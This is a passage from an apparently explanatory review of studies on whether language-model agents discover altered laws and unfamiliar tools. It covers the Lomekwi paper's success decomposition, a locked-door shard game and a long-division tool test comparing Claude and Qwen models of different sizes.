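Prior knowledge may not fully explain the zero result. Altering the recent laws also lowered success, even though the models had no memory of the originals, so the altered formulas are probably inherently harder to find. Still, the models did better on altered versions of recent laws than on altered versions of well-known ones, as we would expect if familiarity interfered, though the two sets of laws may also differ in difficulty.

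When models chose their own experiments, the success rate of the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, on altered recent laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. On altered well-known laws, even the best model found the exact formula in only one of 60 attempts.

The results show that familiar rules may still cause trouble for models far stronger than GPT-4. They don't imply that GPT-6 Astra would fail to learn a new pickaxe recipe, because a Minecraft recipe is much simpler than most of these formulas and an agent can test it many times.

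### Lomekwi: success with and without a tool

*Lomekwi* reports a result that seems to contradict the others. In its experiments, larger models were often less likely to discover a useful tool. The paper divides the chance of success, S, into separate parts:

```
S = C × R × E + G

C (curiosity):    chance of having the tool's ingredients
R (recognition):  chance of building the tool,
                  given the ingredients
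E (efficiency):   chance of succeeding, given the tool
G (grind):        chance of succeeding without building it
```

In the paper's rotten flesh example, C is Voyager's chance of seeing a zombie, R its chance of recognising what zombies drop, and E its chance of killing one. Suppose C is 90% and E is 80%. GPT-4's prior knowledge makes R equal to 1, so the agent gets the flesh 72% of the time. If it had to discover that zombies drop rotten flesh, and did so one time in ten, it would succeed about 7% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the three probabilities in Voyager.

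The main experiment is a text game with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and one of two to four kinds of shard. One particular pair of shards combines into a machine that can produce the key to any door. The prompt doesn't mention the machine, and single letters replace the names of the objects, so the model can't guess what they do.

The agent can also win by examining doors until it has every key, but this is slower and less reliable than building the machine. With ten doors, the agent has 47 actions, which is enough for this method to work about 81% of the time.

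Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and seven Qwen models each played 180 games. Success generally rose with model size, but Claude Opus built the machine less often than Claude Haiku, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter version. The difference was in R, as the larger models usually had the right shards but didn't combine them.

The downward trend doesn't cover every model tested, because the graphs leave out four Qwen models that built the machine too rarely to give precise estimates of E. One of them is the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, so recognition didn't simply fall with size in that family.

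### Does the experiment measure recognition?

A second experiment tries to isolate recognition. The model must solve a long-division problem with access to 4 to 20 tools that have uninformative names. One tool supposedly gives the answer, but every tool returns "no result". The researchers then treat each tool in turn as the correct one and count a discovery if the model called it. The recognition score is therefore just the share of tools the model tried.

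| Qwen 3.5 model | Share of tools tried | Problems solved by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.29 | 35 of 180 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.02 | 157 of 180 |

The larger model could usually do the division itself, so it had little reason to try the tools. The prompt also told it to work efficiently and didn't say that any tool would help. When a revised prompt stated that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the model's score rose from 0.02 to 0.60. The largest Qwen 2.5 model's score rose from 0.15 to 0.89, and the largest Qwen 3 model's rose from 0.06 to 0.85.

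These results show that some larger models try unknown tools less often when they have no hint that a tool will help, which doesn't support the claim that larger models are worse at recognising what a tool can do. The researchers accept much of this explanation.

Reluctance to try tools can still be a weakness. The largest Qwen 3 model solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it hardly tried the tools until the prompt encouraged it to. But the division test shows little about how the strongest models of 2026 would behave, because it covered only Qwen models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in those that had it.

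The vault and division tests also differ from a changed Minecraft recipe in that the agent can succeed without discovering anything. If a stone pickaxe requires coal instead of sticks, the old recipe fails and the agent has a reason to experiment. A closer comparison would be an update that kept the old recipe and added one that needed fewer materials. An agent that never experimented would keep using the old recipe, and its success rate would stay the same.
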